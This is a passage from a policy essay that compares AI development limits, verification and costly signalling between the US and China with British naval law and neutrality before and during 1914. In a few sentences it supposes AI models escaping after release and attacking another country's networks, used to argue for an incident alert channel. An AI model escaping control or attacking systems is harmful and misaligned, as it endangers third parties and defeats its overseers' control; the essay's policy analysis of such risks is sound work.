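Until inspection improves, a developer or state could try to show its intentions by giving something up. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner (2023) applied the theory of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They used the four mechanisms in Quek's experiments, including instalment costs, which a state or company continues to bear over time. One of their examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude until a competitor had released a similar product. They thought the lost revenue made the company's concern for safety more credible.

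The example also shows how a signal can fail to reach its audience, since a competitor that did not know the model existed could not have noticed the delay.

A pause in training is similarly hard to price. Suppose a developer leaves idle 100,000 chips that it could have rented out for $2 an hour each. The pause costs it $4.8 million a day. If it uses the chips to serve its customers instead, it loses almost nothing in the short run, although it still falls behind in research. A rival could learn from the pause only if it knew what the chips were doing, which again requires verification.

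Agreeing to inspection could be a stronger signal, because a state that planned to cheat would risk exposure, while an honest one would risk only its secrets. But an honest state might also refuse inspection if its secrets were valuable enough, so a refusal, like a British refusal to cut the fleet, would prove little about its intentions.

### How far the naval comparison holds

British law restricted how the Royal Navy could use ships it already had, and the government could lift a restriction with an Order in Council, as it did within weeks in 1914. A state that had refrained from training an AI model would need months to train it before using it. A limit on development is therefore more like a limit on shipbuilding than like the Declaration of Paris, and it could protect a rival more than the Declaration's rules on neutral cargoes did.

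How much warning the other side gets depends on when a violation is detected. If a forbidden training run takes four months and inspectors discover it after one, the other side has three months to object or start its own run, but it has no warning if they discover the run only when the finished model appears. Naval attachés could watch a battleship under construction for years, but nobody has a comparable view of AI training.

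The understanding between Trump and Xi is closer to British maritime law, since it restricts how armed forces may use systems they will have anyway. It also has the same kind of loophole. The signatories of 1856 did not define contraband, and, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, neither government has publicly defined a "major" military operation or explained how much a human must do. In a war, either side could reinterpret these words when speed mattered most, and the British experience with food in 1914 suggests that it probably would.

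Breaches by an AI state or developer would be harder to detect than British ones were. When a British cruiser took the German steamer *Bundesrath* into Durban, her owners knew immediately and Berlin protested. A country under attack could rarely tell whether a person or a machine had approved the strike, and secretly training a model causes no immediate loss that would alert a rival. Employees might report the training, but some at OpenAI already fear the consequences of speaking to outsiders.

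Some AI failures have obvious victims, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The old lesson that injured third parties can help enforce a rule is therefore still useful for systems that escape or cause damage after release, but it is little help in enforcing a limit on development.

Third parties also need the power to act on what they know. German planners gave more weight to American neutrality than to Dutch, because the United States could punish Britain for its seizures. The EU might have similar power over American developers, which want European customers and would have to take a fine seriously. But the AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so the EU cannot enforce restraint over the systems that Washington and Beijing have most reason to fear from each other.

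Britain had another reason to keep its promises. It expected to be neutral in most wars, and the rules benefited it whenever it was. A leading AI developer is always competing, so its closest equivalent is the risk that other people's accidents will harm it. The United States would want a prompt warning if a Chinese model escaped and began attacking American networks, and China would want the same if an American model attacked its own. Both can gain from an alert channel without trusting each other's general intentions, which may be why they agreed on one before they agreed on any limit.

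This interest is weaker than Britain's. A government that reports an accident reveals something about what its systems can do and how badly it protects them, so it may prefer to say nothing. British shipowners, by contrast, had good reason to complain in public.

A rival government could also suspect the United States of wanting rules only to preserve its lead, much as critics suspected Anthropic. American officials encourage this suspicion when they talk about safety while insisting on keeping their technological advantage. A leader that expected to be overtaken would have a better reason to want lasting rules. Bessent, however, thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, so this argument is unlikely to persuade many people in Washington yet.

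The British government also controlled every British warship, so foreign governments could at least tell whose promise mattered. A pause by Anthropic does not bind OpenAI, and neither company can promise anything on behalf of the US armed forces. A Chinese official might believe everything Anthropic said about its next model and still expect the United States to have more powerful AI within a year. To reassure him, the US government would have to restrain all US developers and its own military programmes, and he would need some way to check that it had done so.

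A rival who believed in the leader's restraint might still not slow down. Data centres, like Germany's battleships, have other uses, so they are worth building even with less fear of rivals. If a data centre earns back its full cost from customers, a company would build it however much it trusted its rivals. The same chips could later train a more dangerous model, so greater trust between governments would not by itself stop the capacity to train one from growing.
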